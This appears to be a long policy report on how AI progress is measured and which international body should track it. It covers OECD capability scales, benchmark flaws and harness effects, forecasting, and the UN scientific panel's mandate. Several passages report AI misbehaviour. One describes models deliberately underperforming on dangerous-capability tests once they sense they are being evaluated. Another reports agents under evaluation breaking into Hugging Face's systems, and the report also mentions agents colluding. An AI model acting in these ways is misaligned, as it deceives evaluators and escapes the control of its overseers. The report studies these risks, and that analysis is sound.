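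Two other scales also look out of date. The OECD wrote that language models could not produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge, but a proof of an open conjecture fits that description. On the knowledge scale, level 4 involves learning by interacting with the world. GPT-6 Astra does this in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels, by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to plan its moves. The OECD's examples of level 4 include housework and care for the elderly, so success in puzzle games doesn't settle the rating, but it is reason enough to review it.

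An updated rating would still describe the last two years poorly. In the experts' view, language models were too brittle for level 3 problems at the start of 2025, and by late 2026 they were proving open conjectures. That may count as a single step on the OECD's scale, which is too coarse to show whether progress is speeding up.

The scales are more useful for deciding what to test. Level 5 of this scale would prompt an official to ask whether an AI tutor can notice that a child is being bullied, which no mathematics score would do. The OECD already plans to look for levels that lack good tests and to commission new tests. It would do better to publish those test results separately, with dates, than to combine them into a number from 1 to 5.

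### Why test scores mislead

With new tests, the OECD would face problems that private testers already face. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* describes the main ones, some of which raise scores while others lower them.

Some scores are too high because AI models have memorised published answers. A model that has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test's questions and can solve half of the rest will score 60%, but it would score only 50% on new questions of the same kind. Keeping the questions private helps, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. The questions also become less private with use, because testing a company's model normally means sending them to the company's computers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, calls the set of games it used to test GPT-6 Astra "semi-private".

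A second problem is saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer tells them apart. Chance is part of the reason. If a model has probability *p* of getting each of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two models with true success rates of 95% and 97% take a 200-question test, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about two percentage points. That is as large as the true difference, so the weaker model will quite often score higher. Separating them with reasonable confidence would take almost 800 questions. Writing harder questions is usually a better solution, but they don't stay hard for long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

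Other scores may be too low. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The UN panel warns that a model with this ability could do worse on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, with or without being instructed to. Adding more questions does not solve this problem, because the model can hold back on those too.

The remedy the panel discusses is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Testers can read the reasoning steps that many models write out before they answer, though these are useful only if people can understand them and they reflect what the model is really doing. Testers can also train a small program to predict from the model's internal activity whether, for example, the model is being honest, but this requires much deeper access than a paying customer gets. Neither method can yet correct a suspicious score. For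 now, a public body could at least report how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test, and treat a low score on a dangerous capability as weak evidence of safety.

AI agents use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. These tasks are harder to score than a quiz with an answer key, because they can go wrong at many points and often have more than one acceptable result. The UN panel considers methods for testing agents underdeveloped, and notes that several agents working together can fail in new ways, including collusion. Testers are moving towards realistic environments in which an agent does the work and a program checks the outcome. These environments cost more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have invested enough in them.

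They can also be expensive to run. ARC Prize published the costs of testing GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. The eight runs at medium effort or above, four in each of two test setups, cost about $226,000 in total. A public body could easily afford that once, but would find it harder to test every leading model on a dozen such benchmarks several times a year.

Another approach is to track how AI systems behave with real users after release. Developers can share anonymised statistics on use, and people can report failures. This avoids artificial test conditions, but developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. The approach also misses most use of open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer knowing.

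### One model, two scores

How a test is run can matter as much as which test is chosen. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps as it plays. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI had argued for both features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

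ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses in September. Its best scores were 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. When reasoning effort was lowered from maximum to medium, the standard score fell to 38.6%. On the adapted harness, the score stayed above 98% regardless of effort. More effort also made the test cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

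The adapted harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it, but the model still has to work out the games, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in attributing the higher score to OpenAI's software. A company that uses GPT-6 Astra in its business can turn on the same features, so the higher score may be a better guide to what the model will do there. The standard harness is better for comparing developers because it treats every model the same way.

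The serious mistake would be to mix standard and adapted scores. Between September and November, OpenAI's score on the standard harness rose by 7.6 points, from 62.7% to 70.3%. Someone who compared September's standard score with November's adapted one would see a rise of more than 37 points, nearly five times as much. A journalist or a ministry that collects scores from company announcements could easily do this by accident.

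A host should therefore fix a standard setup, publish it in full and use it for every model. It should report results from each developer's preferred setup separately, and publish the cost of each run and the amount of reasoning allowed. If it changes the standard setup, it should retest some older models so that the two series overlap, much as statistical offices do when they change the basket of goods behind an inflation index. Private testers could do all of this, and ARC Prize already does much of it. But a public body would be well placed to get companies and governments to use the same setup, because intergovernmental bodies are often good at reaching this kind of routine agreement.

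### The OECD's other measures

The OECD also publishes several measures that don't involve testing AI systems. People often cite them in debates about AI progress, though most of them measure something else.

The OECD.AI Index, published in 2026, compares countries. It combines 28 indicators into an overall picture of each country's AI capabilities and its progress in carrying out the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles for governments. According to the OECD, some of the indicators come from its existing policy database and others are new. An index like this has to put very different quantities on one scale and decide how much weight each one gets. A common way to do the first is

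$$s = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where *x* is a country's figure and the other two terms are the lowest and highest figures of any country. If the range runs from 10 to 60, a country with 35 gets a score of 0.5. If the leader then rises to 110, the same country drops to 0.25 without having changed at all. The weights are a matter of judgment, and a different choice can reorder the countries. An index of this kind may tell a government where it is behind its neighbours. It can't show whether AI systems are getting better, because a country can gain points by adopting a new policy while the technology stands still.

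The AI Exposure Measure, from May 2026, is more closely related to technical progress. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's ratings on the nine capability scales with what each occupation requires and calculates the gap. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the job needs. Office and administrative work has the smallest gap, followed by production at 2.0 and food preparation and serving at 2.5. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives gaps of 5.8 for both legal work and teaching, and 6.4 for community and social services.

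By this measure, food preparation is much more exposed to AI than legal work, which is surprising given how well language models handle documents. This is probably because the index adds up gaps across all nine scales, so a job that needs only modest abilities of every kind gets a low total gap, even if no robot on the market can do it cheaply. Adding the scales also treats one level of vision as equal to one level of language, although nothing in how the experts wrote the levels makes them comparable.

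Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* points out that the OECD does not present the measure as a prediction of job losses. Those will also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices. But the measure is meant to help governments think about the next five to ten years, and it has every weakness of the ratings it is based on. If it uses the ratings from November 2024, as seems likely, it leaves out two years of progress. Raising AI's problem-solving rating from 2 to 3 would shrink the gap for every occupation that needs level 3 or above.

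Investment is easier to count than ability, but only after someone decides what counts as AI. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published a common method, which *What gets measured gets managed* summarises. It starts with official statistics on total investment of various kinds, such as equipment, research and training. It then multiplies each total by an estimate of AI's share, drawn from data on patents and education:

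$$I_{\text{AI}} = \sum_k a_k I_k$$

Here *I*<sub>k</sub> is total investment of type *k* and *a*<sub>k</sub> is AI's share of it. This method is a practical answer to Perrault's question about how much of a self-driving car to count as AI, but its results depend heavily on the shares. For the 27 EU countries in 2023, it gives €257 billion of AI investment, and between €220 billion and €294 billion under different assumptions.

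The estimate is almost 13 times the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030, probably more because the definition is broad than because Europe has succeeded. Skills make up 41% of the total and research and development only 13%, or about €33 billion. The method should be good for comparing countries and following trends, since it applies one definition everywhere. It is a weak measure of technical progress because most of the money goes into using AI and training people, and the figures were already nearly two years old when the OECD published them.

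The OECD also runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which tracks cases where AI caused harm or could have. The UN panel mentions it, along with a similar database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as a way of following AI after release. Such databases can reveal new kinds of failure that no tester thought of. Their totals are much less informative, because they may rise when AI becomes more capable or less safe, but also when more people use it or report what goes wrong. Calculating a rate would require knowing how much each system is used, and developers hold most of that information. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, which should make the counts there more complete but harder to compare with earlier years.

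The OECD's capability ratings are its only regular measure that directly describes what AI systems can do, and the OECD has apparently not updated them since 2024.

### Forecasting

Governments care about present abilities largely because they want to know what is coming. In 2020 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi method in *Forecasting AI Progress* to try to work out how researchers should approach that question. In this method, experts answer questions separately, organisers summarise the answers, and the experts then respond to the summary. The team invited 32 experts, and 15 replied. Twelve of those then scored the resulting list of questions and methods from one to five for importance and feasibility.

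The experts ranked the validation of forecasts as most important, followed by how forecasts can inform decision makers (4.54) and which targets matter for practical decisions in the near term (4.48). They also gave high scores to finding good performance metrics (4.26) and judging how much a benchmark reveals (4.20). They rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be at 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of any question.

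Among methods, the experts preferred hybrids of statistics and human judgment (4.52). For example, a forecaster might extend a trend line and then ask specialists whether anything is likely to change it. Identifying clear targets came next (4.29), followed by measures that allow comparison with people (4.20). Extending trends scored 4.07 and was also among the more feasible methods. Prediction markets (3.18) and forecasting tournaments (2.99), in which people compete to predict events, scored much lower. These rankings are fragile because only six people scored the importance of hybrid methods and only five that of human comparisons. They are a reasonable list of ideas but can't show which methods work.

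Extending trends has had at least one famous success. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. They had 30 years of data on a single scale that applied equally to people and machines. *Forecasting AI Progress* contrasts this with predictions of "high-level machine intelligence", which nobody can check against any agreed measure.

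METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, is the closest equivalent to a chess rating for today's AI agents. It compares AI with people and gives forecasters a trend to extend. The UN panel extends it cautiously, writing that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. But the series is short, and METR has already had to add longer tasks to continue it. Expert judgment can also be wrong. The panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much earlier than many experts had expected.

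The OECD has taken a different approach with its four scenarios for 2030. Scenarios help a government prepare for more than one future, but unless the OECD says how likely each scenario is, nobody can tell in 2030 how good its judgment was. The OECD also planned to have expert groups study researchers' plans in 2026 and identify abilities that might be close to a breakthrough. This could be more useful than another set of scenarios if the experts give dates and probabilities.

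Scoring such forecasts is simple. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to event *i*, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An expert who gives an event an 80% chance gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After a few dozen forecasts, a host could see whether its experts do better than a ruler laid along the trend line.

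The difficult part is writing questions that have a definite answer. A forecast about a benchmark is only worth scoring if it names the setup. For example, a prediction made in the spring of 2026 that no AI model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by December would have failed in September on the adapted harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra was still almost 20 points short in November.

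## Choosing a host and writing its mandate

Standard test setups and scored forecasts are only useful if someone maintains them for years. Four existing bodies could maintain them: the OECD, together with the Global Partnership on AI; the UN panel; the International AI Safety Report; and the network of national AI safety and security institutes. Governments did not create any of them mainly to track AI progress, so whichever they choose will need a new or wider mandate.

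### Where the four hosts came from

The oldest plan for an international AI panel came from France and Canada, which announced an International Panel on AI in 2018 and later renamed it the Global Partnership on AI (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, 2020). Erdélyi and Goldsmith had earlier called for a new intergovernmental organisation to set AI standards, but by 2020 they thought an existing body, such as the partnership or the OECD's AI policy observatory, might do instead.

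The partnership grew to 28 countries and the EU, and its experts researched a range of AI issues. It never became the scientific authority that the word "panel" had implied, and in 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's. The OECD now describes it as a "multistakeholder initiative" that connects AI theory with practice. It is useful for tracking AI progress mainly because it includes a few countries outside the OECD, most importantly India.

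The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made governments want something faster. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with support from 28 countries and the EU. At first, according to Pouget and colleagues, Yoshua Bengio had full editorial control as chair, while representatives of 30 countries could comment on drafts and publish dissents. The Irish representative published a dissent objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". The interim report came out in May 2024, six months after the summit.

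The *International AI Safety Report* started with a one-year mandate but has continued. The 2026 edition drew on more than 100 experts and on contributions from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The report still depends on commitments governments made at summits, which are easier to drop than a treaty or a UN resolution.

The institutes' network also grew out of the summits. By August 2024, ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up AI safety institutes and announced that they would form a network. Its members, which do not include China, have since run joint tests of AI models. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes a tracker's work quite well.

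The UN panel is the newest of the four and the only one that the General Assembly created. Its members come from 37 countries.

| Host | Membership | Speed | Technical skill | Freedom from governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD with the Global Partnership on AI | About 40 mostly rich states, plus India and a few others; not China or Russia | Annual reports and rolling databases; capability ratings apparently unchanged since 2024 | Strong in statistics and surveys; own AI tests planned for 2027 | Fair for staff papers; member states must agree to committee reports |
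| UN panel | 40 experts from every UN region, including China and Russia | Annual report, plus thematic briefs | Strong in reviewing research; runs no tests | High for content; the General Assembly controls the mandate |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts; 29 countries contribute | Annual | Strong in reviewing research; runs no tests | High for content; governments decide whether it continues |
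| Institutes' network | Ten countries and the EU; not China | Can test new models quickly; no regular joint report | Strongest, with engineers who test frontier models | Low, since most institutes are part of a government |

Pouget and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 while looking for a permanent home for the Safety Report. They judged each candidate's competence, independence, inclusiveness and "robustness", meaning its ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes. They rated the OECD "strong" for competence, largely because of its long record of annual expert reports, and "mixed" on everything else. They rated the institutes' network "strong" for robustness because it had few members, which were on good terms, but "weak" for inclusiveness. They rated its competence "uncertain" because the institutes were so new.

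The International Science Council, a nongovernmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies, was another candidate. It scored well on independence and inclusiveness, but it often raises money project by project, which suits a one-off study better than a series that must continue for decades.

These ratings are for a host that reviews research. If the host will run tests instead, technical skill matters much more, and the network ranks higher. Its main problem would then be its small membership, because a Chinese laboratory has little reason to accept figures from a group that excludes China.

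### How governments negotiated the UN panel

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the body spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions and concluded that these discussions needed a scientific basis. Its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI policy. That September, member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The compact left the details to negotiations that lasted until August 2025.

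Those negotiations narrowed the panel's planned job. According to CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, an early paper would have had the panel assess AI's "risks, opportunities, and capabilities", watch for new developments and start research on gaps in countries' capacity. The first full draft, from March 2025, still included capabilities. By June, the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limited the panel to existing research.

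The final text of the panel's mandate covers "opportunities, risks and impacts" but doesn't mention capabilities. The panel has read this broadly, and its first report covers what AI systems can do in some depth. But a government that disliked a finding about capabilities could argue that the subject is outside the mandate. If a host is supposed to track AI progress, its founding text should mention capabilities explicitly.

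The most contentious issue was the panel's link to governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026). His group wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU stressed that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' summary in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The developing countries said they had shown "considerable flexibility".

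Both sides had a reasonable case. Developing countries have few AI companies and few well-known AI researchers, so without a formal role for governments they risked getting a panel that worked on other people's priorities. Richer countries could point to climate science, where governments have fought over the wording of summaries for decades. Rich countries also give up less when a panel is independent of governments, because their scientists are likely to be prominent on any panel chosen for expertise.

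Oweke was a participant on one side, but he also openly describes a problem inside the UN. Its agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, so they lobby governments. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative support. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on a working group of many UN agencies. The outcome was at best a compromise. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the digital technologies office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and its education, science and culture agency (UNESCO).

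Some observers thought the drafts were giving governments too much power. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, welcomed the first revision's proposal for an independent committee to help oversee the choice of members, but called the second revision "a clear regression" because the appointment process had become more state-centred.

### What resolution 79/325 settled

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and up to three vice-chairs.

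The panel must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without recommending policies. It can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The UN held an open call for members from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each of the 40 places. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the ITU, UNESCO and the digital technologies office reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended exactly 40 people, so governments could object to the list but had no alternatives to choose from. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026, over American opposition.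 Most of the selection therefore took place inside the UN, even though governments had wanted to protect the panel from the UN.

Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate before then, during a review of the Global Digital Compact at the session that begins in September 2027.

The resolution contains almost nothing about how the panel should work. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". The members therefore had to invent procedures while writing their first report, mostly over video calls.

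Bengio described the result in June at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and members ranked the ones they wanted to join. Anyone could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content. After a meeting in Madrid in April, at least one volunteer from each group joined a small editorial team to handle urgent decisions. Most members attended two or three meetings a week.

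This seems a sensible way to write a report in three months. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not published how it selects topics, weighs evidence or decides what to write when members disagree. Bengio described who did the drafting, but that doesn't settle those points. Tucker and colleagues, one of whom sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, also want it to publish each member's interests, which candidates had to disclose when they applied. Four members work mainly for large American technology firms.

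The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. A tracker should probably publish declarations as the European agency does, because a reader who sees one company's model at the top of a table will want to know who ran the test.

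### What "existing research" leaves out

For tracking AI progress, the most important phrase in the panel's mandate is "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Under this wording, the panel cannot produce new data, for example by paying someone to run a model on a new set of tasks. But it can do more analysis than it has done so far, such as recalculating a published trend, putting error bars on it or checking whether two groups' figures agree.

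As a result, the panel cannot track AI progress beyond what others have measured. In the summer of 2026 it could not extend METR's time-horizon series past the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, and had to wait for METR to add longer ones in November. If METR had lost its funding before then, the panel's best evidence on AI agents would have stopped being updated.

The panel's *Preliminary Report* lists other gaps. There are no standard ways to measure and report AI's environmental effects over a system's whole life. Researchers know more about how AI cuts the cost of existing tasks than about what it adds through new goods and services. There is little evidence on whether AI policies work. The list would help anyone deciding what to fund, but the panel can't fill the gaps itself.

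The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (November 2026) shows the same limit on a smaller scale. It summarises evidence that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can bypass its safety protections more easily in some of them. The panel finds that test sets written with native speakers let countries check how AI works in their own languages, but it has no mandate to write any.

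Limiting the panel to reviews makes sense because a body that runs tests needs engineers and a much larger budget, and companies will dispute its results. Forty part-time experts could not have built a testing laboratory in the three months they had. The limit also reduced what governments had to agree on, at a time when they could not even agree on the panel's procedures.

The panel could partly work around the limit. It may consult outside experts informally, so it could publish a list of the measurements it most needs and ask the national institutes to make them. Once the institutes published their results, those would count as existing research. The panel has also said it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set. But nobody has to answer an informal request, and a time series needs someone who is required to produce the next year's figure even if the subject has become unfashionable.

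### Two panels with a plenary of states

Supporters of an "IPCC for AI" usually have the IPCC's authority in mind, and much of that authority comes from governments. All the IPCC's member states meet in its plenary, and governments help choose the questions and review drafts. Scientists write the full reports, but representatives of 195 governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes five to seven years.

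The biodiversity panel, IPBES, also has a plenary, but its procedures are lighter. Governments help define the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, usually with less line-by-line scrutiny. Working groups form and dissolve as needed. They can draw on government reports, nonprofit publications and indigenous knowledge as well as journal articles. According to Oweke, the panel's cycle lasts three years. A 2019 review found that IPBES needed to do more to influence policy, so its flexibility may have made it somewhat less relevant.

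Either cycle would be far too slow for AI. A three-year assessment that began when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 would reach governments in 2028.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no plenary, and the most obvious benefit is that it can publish faster, as its first thematic brief shows. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the panel published its assessment of the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control AI agents.

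The panel released that brief before it had been fully edited, in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. A plenary that included the United States would be very unlikely to approve such a text about an American company, line by line, in two months. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That matters less for a brief that interprets a well-documented event than for a new series of figures, where an early mistake can affect every later comparison.

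The lack of a plenary also protects the content of the panel's reports. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter them. Formally, they can't. The UN says it does not review or approve the findings. Governments still have indirect influence, because they appoint the members and can rewrite the mandate.

The UN panel lacks governments' commitment to its findings. No government has approved its report, so any government can ignore it with little consequence. By contrast, a government that has approved an IPCC summary finds it awkward to call it wrong a year later. Its officials have also spent years learning the subject and getting to know their counterparts, which Pouget and colleagues consider valuable in itself. States' only regular ways to tell the UN panel what they need to know are the Dialogue and the meetings with the General Assembly.

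Even without a plenary, the panel's scientists had to compromise. Co-chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She found that differences between nations were not the hard part, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that Chinese and American experts can work together. But if 40 people must agree on one date for a future capability, they will probably choose something in the middle, and readers will not learn if a quarter of them expect it next year. A host should publish the whole range of its experts' forecasts, which would also make it possible to score each expert later.

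The UN already has another model in UNSCEAR, its committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Governments give it data, ask for reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit. Their objection is fair for a report on everything from jobs to elections, but much weaker for a table of test results, which is more like a table of radiation doses than a summary of climate policy.

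### A council with votes but no veto

Another proposal came from Oxford during the negotiations. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) responded to the March draft, which provided for two committees. One would have had 40 members elected by the General Assembly, and the other would have had 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. All would have served in a personal capacity.

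Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the larger committee with a council of 40 states and have independent experts write the reports. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. They modeled the council on the governing councils of the UN's aviation and nuclear agencies, which are about the same size. Four working groups, including one on AI capabilities and risks, would each publish twice a year.

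The footnotes are a clever idea because they would let a government record its objection without forcing everyone else to accept weaker wording. But the council would also have to approve the final report, by two thirds if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen states that disliked a report could therefore block it, and although they could not edit it themselves, the threat might be enough to get the wording changed. For a tracker, it would be better to keep the footnotes and drop the approval vote.

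In the final resolution, governments took the 40 members from one committee and the experts from the other. They left out the council, which was the only part of the Oxford design that would have given states a defined role.

### Why one institution may not be enough

In a paper from a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School, Pouget and colleagues argue that no single institution can satisfy all the demands on an international assessment. A broad scope attracts more countries, because many care more about missing AI's benefits than about its extreme risks, but it slows the work and gives governments more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but excludes much of the newest evidence, which companies hold or researchers publish informally. Involving officials makes them more likely to accept the findings, but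 also more likely to water them down. The paper mentions accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

This is why they recommended two reports: a slow, broad one from the UN and its member states, and a faster one, controlled by scientists, on advanced AI. The bodies producing them would share some staff or advisers and might sign a formal agreement, but neither would wait for the other. An article on the OECD's website, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, called the plan "the beginnings of a solution".

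Governments followed only half of this advice. The Safety Report has continued, but the UN now has an annual report controlled by scientists instead of the slow process that Pouget and colleagues had in mind. They had specifically warned against such a report because they feared it would dilute the discussion of AI's risks and lack the legitimacy that states' involvement brings.

The first fear, dilution, has mostly not come true. Only one of the panel's seven working groups covers AI science, but the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control over AI agents. The second fear looks better founded, since the panel carries the UN's name without any government's approval. Scientists now produce two annual reviews, but states have no process for working through the evidence together.

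The case for dividing the work is even stronger if it includes measurement. Pouget and colleagues did not propose this; they wanted both reports to draw on existing studies. Testing frontier models requires engineers who can act within days of a release, and a committee representing every region of the world is poorly suited to managing them. It is much better at deciding which languages and subjects the tests should cover, and at explaining the results to governments that had no part in producing them.

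The argument for splitting the work has limits, because each body can assume that another is responsible for the tedious parts. Four international bodies have some interest in AI capabilities, but no one is currently required to maintain a public series on them. Pouget and colleagues themselves thought that if only one report were possible, the UN should probably lead it.

### The OECD's case for itself

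In March 2024, when the UN's advisory body asked for comments on its interim report, the OECD proposed a division of labour in *OECD Input to the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024). It credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in building countries' capacity, using AI for social benefit and protecting human rights. It described its own main function as providing a forum for expert analysis and sharing good practice, including with business.

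The submission went through the advisory body's list of possible international functions. For a review of AI policies every six months, the OECD offered its policy database, which already covered 70 jurisdictions and could expand to more UN members. For horizon scanning, it offered to let a UN representative join its expert group on AI futures. The function closest to tracking what frontier models can do was rating existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from no risk to "untenable" risk. For this, the OECD referred to its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems and suggested joint workshops.

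So the OECD had the most to offer on policies and the least on testing models. It has since published its AI Capability Indicators, but they have not fixed this weakness. After the UN panel's first report came out, the OECD listed the OECD resources that the panel had cited: its AI index, incidents monitor, policy observatory and the Global Partnership on AI. The list does not include the capability indicators. For evidence on what AI can do, the panel used Epoch AI and METR instead.

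The OECD's contribution to the April 2026 consultations on the Global Dialogue was more modest. It supported the Dialogue's aim of building on existing efforts and stressed compatibility between countries' approaches to AI governance. This role would involve coordinating policy and would not require the OECD to test anything.

The policy database covers many countries outside the OECD, including some in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because a country can supply data without having a vote. The OECD could accept test results in the same way, including those from a Chinese institute that used the agreed setup. China might refuse because it would not be an equal partner, but this arrangement would be much easier than changing the OECD's membership.

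The UN panel views the alternatives to the UN less favourably. Its report describes the existing venues where AI developers, governments and scientists can talk to each other, including the OECD's partnership and the institutes' network, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The panel suggests a UN platform that would include every country and complement these venues. The criticism is fair, but a UN panel and the OECD can both be expected to find a large role for their own institutions.

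### What a tracker's mandate should include

If governments want the panel to do more than review research, they could use the 2027 review to change its terms. The simplest change would be to name AI capabilities as a subject and allow the panel to commission measurements. National institutes could run the tests, and the OECD's statisticians could help keep the measurements consistent over time. The panel would choose what to cover and interpret the results, which would require a small technical staff but no laboratory.

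Whichever host they choose, governments should require it to repeat certain measurements on fixed dates, since even a good body may otherwise drop a series when a more exciting subject comes along. Governments could have a few weeks to comment before publication, and the host could print their objections next to the results, but it should not need their approval to publish. The mandate should also require the host to publish its rules for handling disagreement before its first report, to avoid the problem that Tucker and colleagues found with the UN panel.

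The exclusion of military AI needs more precise wording. A test of whether a commercial model can help someone attack a computer network is relevant to both crime and warfare. The mandate could exclude military systems but explicitly allow tests of any model the public can use.

Reopening the resolution would let governments that wanted more control over the panel in 2025 ask for it again. A separate agreement between the panel, the OECD and the institutes' network would avoid this risk and could start sooner. The General Assembly would not have to amend anything, as long as the institutes published their results and the panel only analysed them. But any of the three could withdraw, so the agreement would suit a trial of a year or two better than a permanent series.

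## Securing governments' support, money and staff

Even with the right mandate, a host institution would depend on governments for votes, money, experts on loan, national data and some commitment to use the results. The UN panel won its vote easily but has had much less success in getting the other four.

### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 without a vote, as no state asked for one. Six months later, the United States asked for a vote on appointing the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

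The American representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she thought the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance went far beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also argued that AI will determine economic and strategic competition this century, and that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" AI.

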